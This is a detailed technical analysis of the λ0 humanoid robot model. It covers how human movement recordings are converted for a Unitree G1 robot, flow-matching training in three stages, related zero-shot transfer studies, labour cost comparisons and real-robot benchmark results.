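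Jiang and colleagues' basket experiment gives the most direct evidence on grasping. A model trained on data with a 6.48-centimetre error reached the basket in half of its 20 trials and never picked it up, while one trained on data with a 1.65-centimetre error picked it up in 18 of 20. The 1.65 figure leaves out the controller's delay, because the researchers shifted the hand's path in time before measuring. Comparing hand and target at the same instant gives 3.59 centimetres, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with λ0's 3.83. By that measure, an error of just under 4 centimetres can be small enough to grasp a basket handle.

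λ0 may also tolerate more error than these models, which learned their tasks only from human recordings. It trains on robot demonstrations afterwards, and those don't contain conversion errors. Errors that vary at random from one recording to the next should partly cancel out as well, while a hand that is always too low would teach λ0 to reach too low.

Another reason not to give the three corrections too much credit for λ0's results is that Xu and colleagues described a simpler conversion in September. It only ran the human movement through SONIC and mapped the fingers to the robot's hands, which is essentially the fallback in the October paper. Both papers report the same scores, so if the September description is accurate, λ0 achieved them with much less precise hand positions in its human data.

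### Making the pictures match

λ0 also has to cope with the fact that its human recordings show human arms. The cameras already match in model and approximate height. To deal with the arms, a program called SAM2 marks the pixels that belong to the person's forearms and wrist trackers, and another, DiffuEraser, fills the gap with a plausible background. The developers then draw in the G1's arms, using the joint positions from the corrected movement, and fit them to where the person's arms were.

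The fixed hand targets also help here. The cup and the point where the hand meets it stay in the same place in the picture, so the drawn arm and the motion token represent roughly the same reach.

The masks cover the forearms and trackers but not the hands. In Chen and colleagues' project, the people and the robot wore matching blue gloves, which made their hands look alike. The *λ0* paper mentions no such gloves for HumanVerse, so many of its pictures probably show human hands on robot arms.

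It isn't clear how much the drawn arms help. Chen and colleagues also varied their training images with random crops, small rotations and changes of colour. Adding robot arms to these varied images raised the average score on three arm tasks from 43% to 48%, but lowered the score for closing the laptop. Jiang and colleagues left the people in their images unaltered, and their robot still picked up the basket in most trials.

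The camera also still moves differently. A G1 sways and leans in its own way, which random crops and rotations only roughly imitate. And if a person walks 3.5 metres in five steps, a robot with proportionally shorter steps covers about 2.8, so the counter gets closer more slowly in its camera than in the recording. The developers don't correct the pictures for this, but the robot can keep walking until the counter looks close enough. That should work as long as λ0 has learned to respond to what it sees rather than to repeat a fixed number of steps.

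Very small movements can disappear. Jiang and colleagues found that a short step or a slight lift of the leg sometimes produced almost no movement in the simulated G1. They showed demonstrators the simulated robot live, so that people could exaggerate a movement until the robot made it. The HumanVerse collectors worked from loose prompts in homes and shops, and the λ0 paper describes no live preview for them. Correcting the hands afterwards doesn't restore small foot movements that SONIC has smoothed away.

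## The model and its three stages of training

The conversion turns each human recording into many small examples. Training adjusts λ0's weights until its output comes close to the movement in each example.

### From a camera image to a movement

λ0 consists of two connected neural networks. The backbone, Qwen3.5-2B, processes a picture and a text instruction, such as "put the bottle in the bin". The action expert uses the result to generate the robot's movement.

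The backbone takes one picture from the head camera, the instruction, and the 44 numbers for the robot's joints, hand commands and tilt. Because a language model takes text, the developers write the 44 numbers as text, using a method from π0.5, an earlier robot model by the American company Physical Intelligence. They scale each number to between −1 and 1, divide that range into 256 equal bins, and add the bin's number to the end of the instruction. A knee angle that scales to 0.3 becomes "166". If the knee's full range were 120 degrees, each bin would cover about half a degree, so rounding loses very little precision.

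This input lacks some information that a person would use. It includes no earlier pictures, so if the robot turns and the bin goes out of view, λ0 has no record of where the bin was. The hand numbers are commands, which show how far the fingers should have closed but not whether they are holding anything. If the bottle slips out, λ0 can detect that only from the camera.

The backbone processes its input in a series of layers and passes information from these layers, not just a final summary, to every layer of the action expert. This probably helps with tasks such as grasping a bottle, for which λ0 needs to represent both what the object is and where it is. The early layers of such networks tend to keep more detail about where things are, while later ones represent more of what they are.

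The action expert then generates 50 steps of movement, or one second at SONIC's rate of 50 steps a second. Each step consists of 76 numbers. Of these, 64 form the motion token that SONIC turns into joint commands, and the other 12 are finger commands, six for each hand. In the bottle example, the tokens might encode a step forward and a slight lean, while the finger commands keep the hand open and then begin to close it.

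The action expert produces all 3,800 numbers for one second of movement together. The backbone could write them out as text, one at a time, but at 100 numbers a second this would take 38 seconds.

### Flow matching

Training the action expert to output a movement directly, by penalising the squared difference from the demonstration, would be simplest but works badly when there are several good ways to do a task.

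Suppose a chair stands between the robot and the table. People walk around it on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. If we simplify the action to a single number, *a*, with +1 for left and −1 for right, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which takes the robot straight into the chair.

λ0 instead uses flow matching, a method that starts with random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible action. For each training example, the software takes an action *a* from a demonstration, draws a random number ε from a bell curve centred on zero, and picks a random *s* between 0 and 1. It then mixes the action and the noise:

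x_s = (1 − s)ε + s·a

At s = 0 the result is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstrated action. In between, x moves along a straight line at a constant velocity of a − ε. The action expert receives x_s and *s*, along with the backbone's information about the scene, and has to predict this velocity. It doesn't receive *a* or ε separately. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

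(predicted velocity − (a − ε))²

For example, suppose the noise is 0.5 and the demonstration goes left, so a = 1. The target velocity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At s = 0.4, the mixture is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the action expert predicts a velocity of 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If the noise is the same but the demonstration goes right, the target velocity is −1.5 and the mixture is −0.1.

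When the robot is running there is no demonstration. The software draws some noise and moves it in ten steps, a procedure known as Euler's method. Each step adds a tenth of the predicted velocity:

new x = x + 0.1 × predicted velocity

Starting again from 0.5, left and right are equally likely at first. Their velocities are 0.5 and −1.5, so the best prediction is the average, −0.5, and x moves to 0.45. This looks like the same mistake as before, because x is heading for the middle. But as *s* grows, x is supposed to contain less noise and more of the action, so a positive x becomes stronger evidence for a demonstration that went left. The best prediction at each step is

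velocity = (expected action − x) / (1 − s)

where the expected action is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the current x. The table follows a perfectly trained model through all ten steps.

| Step | s | x before | Expected action | Velocity | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.44 | 0.41 |
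| 3 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The robot goes left. If the noise had been −0.5, every sign would be reversed and the robot would go right. The random starting point therefore determines which way the robot goes, and it doesn't walk into the chair.

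λ0 does this with 3,800 numbers at once. The velocity of each one depends on all the others, so the second half of the movement should go round the same side of the chair as the first. A real network only approximates the ideal velocities, and it can still produce a poor compromise if it has seen too few examples of either route.

### Missing data and delays

The human recordings have gaps, mostly where an object hid the fingers. In the loss, the validity masks become a factor *m*, which is 1 for a usable number and 0 for a missing one:

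loss = Σ m × (predicted velocity − (a − ε))² / Σ m

If the right hand is out of sight for 20 of the 50 steps, the loss leaves out 120 numbers and averages over the other 3,680, so λ0 is not penalized for what it predicts for that hand during those steps.

Apart from the mask, the loss gives every number the same weight, and the *λ0* paper states that its developers did not reweight the hands. The motion token supplies 64 of the 76 numbers in each step, so it accounts for 84% of the terms in the loss, and each hand for 8%. The hands' share is even lower in recordings where they are often hidden. A bad grip can ruin a task while adding little to the loss, so giving the hands more weight might be worth testing.

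Timing is also a problem, because the robot keeps moving while λ0 computes its next second of movement. If the computation takes a tenth of a second, the robot carries out five more steps of the old plan before the new one is ready. A new plan that ignores those steps could make the robot jerk, or even send it round the other side of the chair.

To prevent this, the developers train λ0 to continue a movement that has already begun. In half the training examples, they give it up to eight steps of the correct action with no noise added, and it has to generate the rest. The given steps don't count towards the loss. Eight steps last 0.16 seconds, so this should cover delays of about that length.

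### The three stages

Training consists of 350,000 updates, each a small adjustment of the model's weights after a batch of examples. Each stage uses data closer to the real robot than the stage before.

| Stage | Data | What λ0 learns to predict | Parts trained | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: pretraining | Seven public first-person datasets | Future positions of both hands, as text | Backbone | 200,000 |
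| II: mid-training | HumanVerse, converted to the G1's format | Motion tokens and finger commands | Backbone, action expert, input and output layers for human data | 100,000 |
| III: post-training | Demonstrations recorded with the robot | Motion tokens and finger commands | Backbone, action expert, input and output layers for robot data | 50,000 |

Stage I uses EgoDex, EgoVerse, HO-Cap, HOI4D, HoloAssist, HOT3D and VITRA-1M. VITRA-1M draws on several older video collections, including Ego4D. Where a dataset has no measured hand positions, the developers use estimates from open-source software, so the quality of the labels varies.

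From a picture, an instruction and the current position of both hands, the backbone has to predict where the hands go next. It takes 69 numbers to describe each hand:

3 (wrist position) + 6 (wrist rotation) + 20 × 3 (the other joints) = 69

Three angles would be enough to describe the rotation, but an angle jumps from 359 degrees to 0 when the hand has barely moved, while the six numbers change smoothly. Both hands together take 138 numbers. The developers sort each number into one of 256 bins and write the result as text, as they do with the robot's state. The backbone can then learn hand movement the way language models learn to continue a sentence. This stage doesn't involve legs, balance or a robot.

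The seven datasets differ enormously in size. EgoDex has 829 hours and HOT3D only 13.9, so if the developers had sampled in proportion to size, EgoDex would have supplied about 60 times as many examples. That would nearly drown out HOT3D, even though it may contain objects and rooms that EgoDex lacks. Equal shares would have the opposite problem, with λ0 seeing the same few hours of HOT3D again and again. The developers compromise by making a dataset's share proportional to the square root of N, its number of usable frames:

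share of dataset d = √N(d) / sum of √N over all seven datasets

If frames are proportional to hours, square-root sampling draws about eight times (√60) as many examples from EgoDex as from HOT3D, and each HOT3D frame comes up about eight times as often as an EgoDex frame. The rule is reasonable, but the paper doesn't compare it with other ways of sampling, so there is no direct evidence for it here.

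In Stage II, the developers add the action expert and switch to flow matching. The training examples now come from HumanVerse and use motion tokens instead of hand positions. λ0 learns for the first time that reaching a low shelf involves bending down, or that moving a box across a room involves walking. The backbone keeps training from where Stage I left it. The model still learns from human movements, although its output has the same format as a command to the G1.

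Stage III uses teleoperated demonstrations, which are free of conversion errors and train λ0 on the specific tasks it will perform. The *λ0* paper doesn't specify how many robot demonstrations the developers used for the four main tasks, so it is hard to judge how much robot data λ0 still needs.

Between stages, the developers don't simply carry over the latest weights. They keep a running average and update it after every adjustment:

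average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

The most recent batches shift the weights somewhat at random, and averaging them over roughly the last thousand updates smooths this out. The next stage starts with the averaged weights.

### Separate layers for human and robot data

Converted human data and robot data have the same format, with 44 numbers for the state and 76 for each step of the action. λ0's action expert still has separate input and output layers for each kind of data, an approach the developers take from an earlier model called X-VLA. The input layer turns the noisy action into the action expert's internal representation, and the output layer turns the result into 76 velocities. All the data share the layers in between.

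λ0 has separate output layers for human and robot data because the commands can differ in content even when they share a format. Suppose the software that estimates finger positions makes people's hands look slightly more closed than they are, so that all the converted finger commands are 0.1 too high. The human output layer can learn to add 0.1, while the robot output layer adds nothing. With only one output layer, λ0 would have to learn some mixture of the two or infer from the picture whether to add 0.1.

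λ0 also has 32 soft prompts for each kind of data. These are strings of numbers that go into the network together with the rest of the input, like extra words in an instruction, except that training chooses their values. They let the shared part of the network behave a little differently for human and robot data.

When λ0 runs on the G1, it uses only the robot's layers and prompts, so it can't use anything it stored in the human ones during Stage II. The robot doesn't need the 0.1 correction stored there, but it would also lose anything useful about walking or grasping that ended up there. The input and output layers are a small part of the model, so most of what λ0 learns about movement probably has to go into the shared network. Another drawback is that the robot's layers get no training until Stage III, when data are scarcest.

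This design also makes it easier to attach λ0 to other robots. In SIMPLE, a simulation benchmark for humanoid loco-manipulation, the developers keep the simulator's own formats for states and commands rather than converting them to the G1's 44 and 76 numbers.

### Why train in stages?

A common alternative is co-training, in which human and robot examples are mixed throughout training. At each update, the model tries to reduce a combined loss:

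loss = w × (loss on human data) + (1 − w) × (loss on robot data)

Researchers have to choose *w*, or equivalently how often to draw each kind of example. The choice matters because there is usually far more human data than robot data. If λ0's developers had 400 robot demonstrations and mixed them with HumanVerse's 32,993 episodes in proportion to their number, only about 1% of the examples would come from the robot, so λ0 could do well on the combined loss while controlling the robot badly. In the staged approach, *w* is 1 in the first two stages and 0 in the third.

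*Ψ₀*, by Wei, Jing and colleagues, argues for training in stages. It considers co-training on large, varied collections of human and humanoid data suboptimal because people and robots have different proportions and move differently, so the model has to fit two kinds of movement at once. If the robot data come last, the model can first learn general things about objects and hands from the human data, then concentrate on learning how the robot moves.

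The main risk of this approach is forgetting. Stage III training doesn't reward λ0 for retaining what it learned about how people clean a shop or cook. The model gets 50,000 updates on a small number of tasks, and each update can overwrite something it learned earlier. According to *WB-WAM* (2026), a paper on another humanoid model, Ψ0 freezes its backbone while its action expert learns from humanoid data, which limits forgetting. λ0's developers keep training the backbone, which lets it adapt to the robot's camera and the appearance of the robot's arms but protects it less against forgetting. Co-training avoids much of the problem because it keeps human examples in the training data.

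Others have had good results with co-training. OpenDriveLab used it for EgoHumanoid and reports that adding human demonstrations improved performance by 51% over robot data alone, with an especially clear benefit in places where the robot had not been trained. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-N-On* that using human data only for "simple pre-training" leaves much of its value unused. They separate general recordings of daily life from recordings of the robot's target task, and study how best to use each.

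These positions conflict less than they seem to. EgoHumanoid's human demonstrations showed the same tasks that the robot was learning, so it makes sense to keep training on them until the end. Most of HumanVerse is unrelated to disposing of a bottle or pushing in a chair, so there is less reason to keep training on it once the robot is practising those tasks. λ0's developers also mix human and robot data when the human recordings are closer to the task. To test whether λ0 could handle objects missing from its robot demonstrations, they trained it jointly on robot demonstrations with one set of objects and human demonstrations that also included the new ones.

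Stage II also distinguishes λ0's staged training from Ψ0's. Ψ0 goes from predicting human hand movements to controlling a humanoid's whole body, so it has to learn about legs and balance from robot data. According to *WB-WAM*, recent humanoid models typically get data in a form the robot's controller can use either mainly from robots or only late in training. λ0 gets 500 hours of such data, before filtering, from people, and if HumanVerse is useful, this is probably the reason.

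None of the experiments in the *λ0* paper test the order of the stages. The developers left out stages and varied the amount of data in Stage II, but they didn't train a version on the same data mixed together, or with Stages I and II swapped. Their results can therefore show that including the human data helps, but not that three stages are better than one well-chosen mixture.

### Two descriptions of the same model

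All of this follows the October paper, which differs from the September one on Stage I and the conversion.

| | September paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained in Stage I | Backbone and action expert | Backbone only |
| Conversion of human movement | Run through SONIC, with finger movements mapped to the robot's hands | The same method as a fallback, plus three corrections to the position of the hands |
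| Success on the real robot | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Success in SIMPLE | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The two papers share more results than the table shows. They have the same scores for every task and every competing model, and for the versions of λ0 with a stage left out. They also have the same figures for how well λ0 predicted movements in HumanVerse recordings that the developers had held back. In both, the prediction error fell by 35.5% on one set of these recordings and by 40.6% on the other as the training data grew from 5% to 100% of the dataset.

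The matching errors in those last figures suggest that both papers report the same training runs. Changing the conversion changes the motion tokens that λ0 has to predict, and changing Stage I changes the weights that it starts Stage II with, so two separate runs would almost certainly have produced slightly different errors. If the runs are the same, at least one paper describes them incorrectly or incompletely, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

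One setting in the October paper fits the September description better than the October paper's own. For Stage I, the paper lists a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and a multiplier of 0.1 that reduces this rate tenfold for the backbone. A separate backbone rate is mainly useful when the developers are also training something else, but the October paper describes training only the backbone in this stage. This is weak evidence, because a list of settings can easily include one that makes no difference.

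The discrepancy leaves it unclear whether the corrected hand positions contributed anything to λ0's score.

The difference between the versions also affects how to interpret the test in which the developers left out Stage II and success fell to 22.5%. In the October version, the action expert is new in Stage II, so without that stage it would have to learn everything from the robot demonstrations. Part of the drop could therefore come from an undertrained action expert and not from the lack of whole-body human data in particular. In the September version, the action expert would already have practiced generating hand movements, so the drop would be better evidence for the value of HumanVerse.

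Alibaba could clarify how the developers trained the action expert by publishing either the training code with the settings for each stage or the weights after Stage I. The partial release that TechNode describes would not be enough.

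## Learning a task without robot demonstrations of it

Two companion projects, EgoHumanoid-V2 (Chen and colleagues) and EgoAlign (Jiang and colleagues), tested the conversion by training models only on converted human recordings of a task, then running them on a real G1 robot. Together they cover seven tasks, and the *λ0* paper combines their results into an average score of 62.2%.

That score comes from the seven-task test, in which all the models use the design of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model, and none was trained on HumanVerse. The researchers instead recorded separate human demonstrations for each task, usually 200. The results are therefore evidence about the conversion method, not about λ0 or its 500 hours of data.

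### What "zero-shot" means here

The researchers call this zero-shot transfer, which in machine learning usually means that a model performs a task without having trained on any examples of it. Here the model does train on examples of the task, but they all come from people. To learn to close a laptop, it gets 200 recordings of a person closing a laptop, converted to the G1's format, and none of a robot doing it. Neither project tried the much harder test of closing a laptop after training only on people cooking and cleaning.

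λ0's main results aren't zero-shot in either sense, because its last training stage uses robot demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

"Without robot demonstrations" also means slightly different things in the two projects. Chen and colleagues started from π0.5's weights, which Physical Intelligence had trained on data from other robots, so their models had already been trained in robot control, but not on robot demonstrations of the target task. Jiang and colleagues used only π0.5's architecture and started from PaliGemma, an ordinary model for pictures and text. In both projects SONIC could already make the G1 walk and keep its balance, so the new model had to learn where to go and what to do with the hands and feet.

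Jiang and colleagues' result is more striking for this reason. Their model learned to pick up a basket and carry it across a room from 200 full recordings and 100 extra recordings of walking with the basket. The full recordings last about 15 seconds each, so they total only about 50 minutes.

### The seven tasks

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four whole-body tasks, which involve reaching, shifting posture or taking a step. The robot presses a laptop shut with its right hand, hooks its left hand into the gap of a fridge door and pulls, opens a curtain by one metre, and pushes a drawer closed with its foot.

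The other three are long-range tasks. In object relocation, the robot picks up a basket, carries it about 10 metres and puts it on a table. In navigation, it walks about 5 metres to a pedal bin and lines itself up with the pedal. In foot interaction, it starts in front of the bin and presses the pedal to open the lid. One model handles both bin tasks.

All seven scores measure progress through a task, not how often the robot finished it. Chen and colleagues divide each task into three steps, and a trial ends at the first failure. If the robot reaches the fridge door but fails to hook its hand into the gap, the trial scores 33%. Jiang and colleagues score trials the same way, with four steps for the basket, two for navigation and three for the pedal.

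| Task | Trials | Progress before alignment | Progress after alignment | Trials completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close laptop | 20 | 0% | 53.3% | At most 50% |
| Open fridge | 20 | 0% | 38.3% | At most 35% |
| Pull curtain | 20 | 28.3% | 53.3% | At most 50% |
| Close drawer | 20 | 56.7% | 61.7% | At most 60% |
| Object relocation | 40 | Not reported | 73.1% | 40% |
| Navigation | 40 | Not reported | 76.3% | 67.5% |
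| Foot interaction | 40 | Not reported | 79.2% | 60% |

The average score is 51.7% for the four whole-body tasks and 76.2% for the long-range ones. Chen and colleagues don't report how many trials their robot completed, but the scores set an upper limit. On the fridge task, the robot had 20 trials of three steps each, and its score of 38.3% means it completed 23 of the 60 steps. Opening the door takes all three steps, so the robot opened it at most seven times. It may have opened it much less often, for example if it usually reached the door but failed to open it. Across all four tasks, the robot finished at most 39 of 80 trials.

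For the long-range tasks, Jiang and colleagues do report completed trials. The robot averaged 76.2% on progress and 55.8% on success. Some of the progress points are easy to get. In the pedal task, for example, the robot brought its foot to the pedal in all 40 trials, so every trial scored at least 33%.

The results also don't show that long-range tasks are easier than closing a laptop, because the two projects divide their tasks into steps differently, start from different weights and use different cameras. The 62.2% average over all seven tasks is a convenient summary, but it doesn't measure any single model or skill.

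"Before alignment" in the table means that the researchers ran the human movement through SONIC without correcting the hands or feet. The effect of the corrections depends on how precise the task is. Without them, the robot never got its hand to the right place above the laptop or at the fridge door, but it sometimes managed to pull the curtain. For the drawer, the corrections reduced the foot's position error only from 7.2 to 5.8 centimetres, and the score hardly changed. For the basket task, Jiang and colleagues tested uncorrected data only on an easier version, with the table straight ahead, and the robot failed at the first step in all 20 trials.

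These tasks are also fairly forgiving. The laptop lid, drawer front and pedal all offer a large area to push on, and the basket was light. Jiang and colleagues describe their tasks as light-load and tolerant of imprecise contact, and they call for better hand accuracy before the method is used for delicate work. None of the seven tasks involves picking up a small object, such as a pen.

### Reaching new locations

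To check whether the model had just memorised one route in the basket task, Jiang and colleagues tested three arrangements: a destination straight ahead, five positions that appeared in the human recordings, and five that didn't. They also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of trials completed in full, with 20 trials per entry.

| Task and version | Straight ahead | Recorded positions | New positions |
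|---|---|---|---|
| Object relocation | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Object relocation, without the 100 extra walking recordings | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Navigation | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Navigation, without the level camera | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| Foot interaction | Not tested | 60% | 60% |

The robot did about as well at new positions as at recorded ones, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised its routes. But the new positions were only half a metre from the recorded ones, so the test does not show that the robot could find a table in an unfamiliar room. The sample was also small. With eight successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

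The robot had more trouble carrying the basket to the table than picking it up. It lifted the basket in 90% of trials at both recorded and new positions, but then often turned wrongly and left the test area or failed to reach the table. The 100 extra recordings of people walking with the basket seem to have helped with this, although the difference was only four trials at recorded positions and two at new ones.

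The forward-facing camera may matter more for λ0. Jiang and colleagues' robot had two cameras, one pointing down at its hands and the floor and one pointing straight ahead. The downward camera covered only the next 2 metres, so the robot needed the forward one to find a bin 5 metres away. Without it, success at new positions fell from 65% to 35%. λ0's images come from a single camera, as does HumanVerse's footage. The navigation results may therefore not carry over to λ0, depending on how far ahead its camera can see.

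Jiang and colleagues also tested walking to the bin and pressing the pedal separately. A useful robot has to do both in a row. If success on one is independent of success on the other, the chance of completing the whole sequence at a new position is

0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39

or about two in five. The real figure could be lower, because a robot that has just walked 5 metres may not be standing as steadily or as well placed as one that starts at the bin.

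### Human and robot data for the same amount of work

These tests show that human recordings can teach a G1 some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. Whether this takes less time than using robot demonstrations depends on how many recordings the robot needs and how long each one takes to make.

Chen and colleagues compared how much time people spent collecting human and robot demonstrations of closing the laptop and pulling the curtain. They measured this in person-seconds (time multiplied by the number of people) and included setup, calibration, fixing faults and putting things back between attempts. Each robot demonstration needed a second person to reset the robot and the scene. On average, a human demonstration took 33.30 person-seconds and a robot demonstration took 140.85, or 4.23 times as much.

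Human data therefore save labour only if it takes fewer than 4.23 human demonstrations to replace one robot demonstration. In this test, four weren't quite enough. Models trained on 200 human demonstrations scored 53.3% on average, and models trained on 50 robot demonstrations scored 60.0%. The total labour was

human: 200 × 33.30 = 6,660 person-seconds

robot: 50 × 140.85 ≈ 7,040 person-seconds

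So the robot data took about 6% more work and gave a score 6.7 points higher. On these figures, each human demonstration takes much less work, but the robot needs so many more human demonstrations that the total work is almost the same.

A robot demonstration took 2.92 times as much labour as a human one for the laptop task and 5.45 times as much for the curtain task, a difference the averages don't show. Combining these ratios with the averages gives approximate figures for each task.

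| | Close laptop | Pull curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per human demonstration | 32 person-seconds | 34 person-seconds |
| Labour per robot demonstration | 94 person-seconds | 188 person-seconds |
| Total for 200 human demonstrations | 6,400 person-seconds | 6,900 person-seconds |
| Total for 50 robot demonstrations | 4,700 person-seconds | 9,400 person-seconds |
| Score with human data | 53.3% | 53.3% |
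| Score with robot data | 63.3% | 56.7% |

For the laptop, human data took 37% more labour than teleoperation and gave a worse result. For the curtain, it took 27% less labour and came within 3.4 points of teleoperation's score. Chen and colleagues call the scores from the two methods comparable, which seems fair for the curtain but generous for the laptop.

They also point out that 100 human demonstrations of closing the laptop took 31% less labour than 50 robot ones, but the score was 48.3%, 15 points below the score with the robot data. Doubling the human demonstrations to 200 added only 5 points. If each further doubling also added 5 points, matching the robot data would take 800 human demonstrations and more than five times the labour of the 50 robot ones. This is a crude extrapolation from two results, although the average score over all four whole-body tasks rose at a similar rate,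 from 38.3% with 25 human demonstrations to 51.7% with 200.

These results are too imprecise to show that robot data works better. Each score comes from 20 trials, and the 6.7-point gap amounts to eight steps out of 120. If scores on individual trials vary by about 40 points, which is typical for this kind of scoring, chance alone would often produce a gap of 9 points between two equally good sets of models.

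The comparison also covers only one level of effort. Chen and colleagues trained models on 6, 12 and 25 robot demonstrations too, which by their average labour figures took about as much labour as 25, 51 and 106 human ones. Their experiment therefore compares the two kinds of data at four levels of roughly equal labour. A lead for robot data at the highest level may not hold at the lower ones, where a handful of demonstrations may cover too few starting positions. It also may not hold for other tasks, since the labour ratio nearly doubled between the laptop and the curtain.

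### Where the 3.4-fold figure comes from

The claim that human collection is 3.4 times faster combines these two tasks with the basket task. Jiang and colleagues timed ten demonstrations of each kind. Teleoperating the robot took 70 seconds, plus 60 to reset the scene, while a person took 15 seconds, plus 10 to reset it. Human collection was therefore 5.2 times faster, at 25 seconds compared with 130.

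The *λ0* paper then averages the two projects' figures, although Chen and colleagues counted labour and Jiang and colleagues counted time on site. To make the figures look alike, Alibaba's researchers halved the labour for the two-person robot demonstrations and rounded the result to 70 seconds.

| Comparison | Robot | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and curtain, measured labour | 140.85 person-seconds | 33.30 person-seconds | 4.2 |
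| Laptop and curtain, approximate time | 70 seconds | 33 seconds | 2.1 |
| Basket, measured time | 130 seconds | 25 seconds | 5.2 |
| Average of the two times | 100 seconds | 29 seconds | 3.4 |

The last row is the published estimate:

(70 + 130) / 2 = 100

(33 + 25) / 2 = 29

100 / 29 ≈ 3.4

The *λ0* paper calls the result an estimate for representative tasks, not a measurement across all of HumanVerse. The number depends heavily on how one counts. If teleoperating the basket task also took two people for the full 130 seconds, comparing labour for all three tasks would give a ratio of nearly 7.

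More importantly, the 3.4 figure measures how quickly people can record demonstrations, not how quickly a robot can learn from them. The laptop and curtain tests suggest that a human demonstration teaches the robot much less than a robot demonstration does. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on robot demonstrations of the basket task, so it's unclear how much of the 5.2-fold advantage would remain after accounting for this difference.

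### Costs that labour figures leave out

Robot data has several disadvantages that person-seconds don't measure. A team has to buy the G1 and its hands, repair them, and replace them when they wear out. With one robot, it can record only one robot demonstration at a time, while ten people with ten sets of trackers can record simultaneously. Jiang and colleagues also left setup out of their times, which for the basket task took 30 minutes with the robot and 5 without. Spread over 200 demonstrations, setup would add only 9 seconds to each robot demonstration and 1.5 to each human one. It would matter much more in short sessions, for example if a team moved to a new place every few demonstrations.

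The biggest advantage of human recordings is probably that people can make them in new places. OpenDriveLab notes that hardware and safety constraints largely confine teleoperation to the laboratory. The laptop and curtain comparison does not measure this advantage, because it tests how well a robot does one known task, and fifty demonstrations in one laboratory may be enough for that. A test in twenty unfamiliar homes could favour the human recordings much more, but neither companion project ran one.

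One drawback of human recordings is that they have to go through the alignment process before use, while robot demonstrations are ready almost immediately. At Chen and colleagues' rate of about 1.5 seconds of processing per frame and 50 frames per second, a ten-second recording takes roughly 12 minutes. Two hundred such recordings would take one of their workstations about 14 hours, even with three running at once. Computer time is cheap compared with a person's time, but the wait means a developer finds out later if a batch of recordings is no good.

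Jiang and colleagues also discarded about 10% of their recordings, which raises the average time needed for each usable basket demonstration from 25 seconds to about 28.

Engineers' labour is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues used special settings to process the fridge movements, and to handle the hand commands and the ends of the recordings for the curtain task. Jiang and colleagues chose which arm joints the software could adjust for the basket task, and replaced the recorded swing of the left arm with an artificial one. Neither team counted the time spent on these decisions. For a single task, a few days of such work could easily exceed the hours saved on recording. The engineering time per task would fall if the same settings worked for hundreds of tasks, as they would have to for a dataset as varied as HumanVerse.

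## How well λ0 performs, and against what

Alibaba's developers tested λ0, after all three stages of training, against four rival models on a real G1, using the bottle, toy, parts-box and chair tasks. The seven-task test used other models. In the four-task trials, λ0 had the most successes on every task, and its lead over three of the rivals is too large to be luck. Its lead over the strongest rival, π0.5, is less certain. In simulation, λ0 is roughly level with several other models.

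### Success and progress

The developers measured success and progress separately. A trial is a success only if the robot finishes the whole task and the result lasts for three seconds. Progress gives points for each completed stage, as in the bottle task:

| Stage of the bottle task | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the bottle | 10 | 10 |
| Grasp it stably | 15 | 25 |
| Lift it clear of the table | 15 | 40 |
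| Arrive at the bin | 15 | 55 |
| Press the pedal to open the lid | 20 | 75 |
| Release the bottle into the bin | 20 | 95 |
| Remain stable afterwards | 5 | 100 |

The robot earns no points for touching the bottle without grasping it, and pressing the pedal counts only if the lid opens wide enough for the bottle. But a stage counts even if an earlier one failed, so a robot could lift the bottle, drop it on the way, walk to the bin, open the lid, and still score 75 points. The two companion projects stopped counting at the first failure, so their progress scores aren't comparable with λ0's.

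Success and progress can also rank two models differently. λ0 put the chair away in six of ten trials and StarVLA, one of the rivals, in only three. Yet StarVLA averaged 82.5% on progress and λ0 77.0%. If every successful trial earned the full 100 points, the failed trials averaged

λ0: (770 − 600) / 4 = 42.5

StarVLA: (825 − 300) / 7 = 75

A robot gets exactly 75 points on this task if it reaches the chair, lines up, takes hold of it and pushes it steadily towards the table, but doesn't get it all the way under. StarVLA therefore seems to have typically failed by leaving the chair sticking out, while λ0's failures more often came around the time it started pushing. λ0 is the better choice for someone who just wants the chair put away, though a developer might find StarVLA's failures easier to fix.

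### Results on the real robot

Of the models compared with λ0, π0.5 had already been trained on data from other kinds of robot, and Ψ0 on the human video in EgoDex. StarVLA is an open-source toolkit for building VLAs. Alibaba's developers used it to build a model on Qwen3-VL-4B, an older and larger model related to λ0's backbone. GR00T N1.6 is NVIDIA's model for humanoids and has about three billion parameters.

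| Model | Bottle | Toy | Parts box | Chair | All trials | 95% interval | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ0 | 5/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 6/10 | 25/40 (62.5%) | 47–76% | 80.4% |
| π0.5 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 16/40 (40.0%) | 26–55% | 54.0% |
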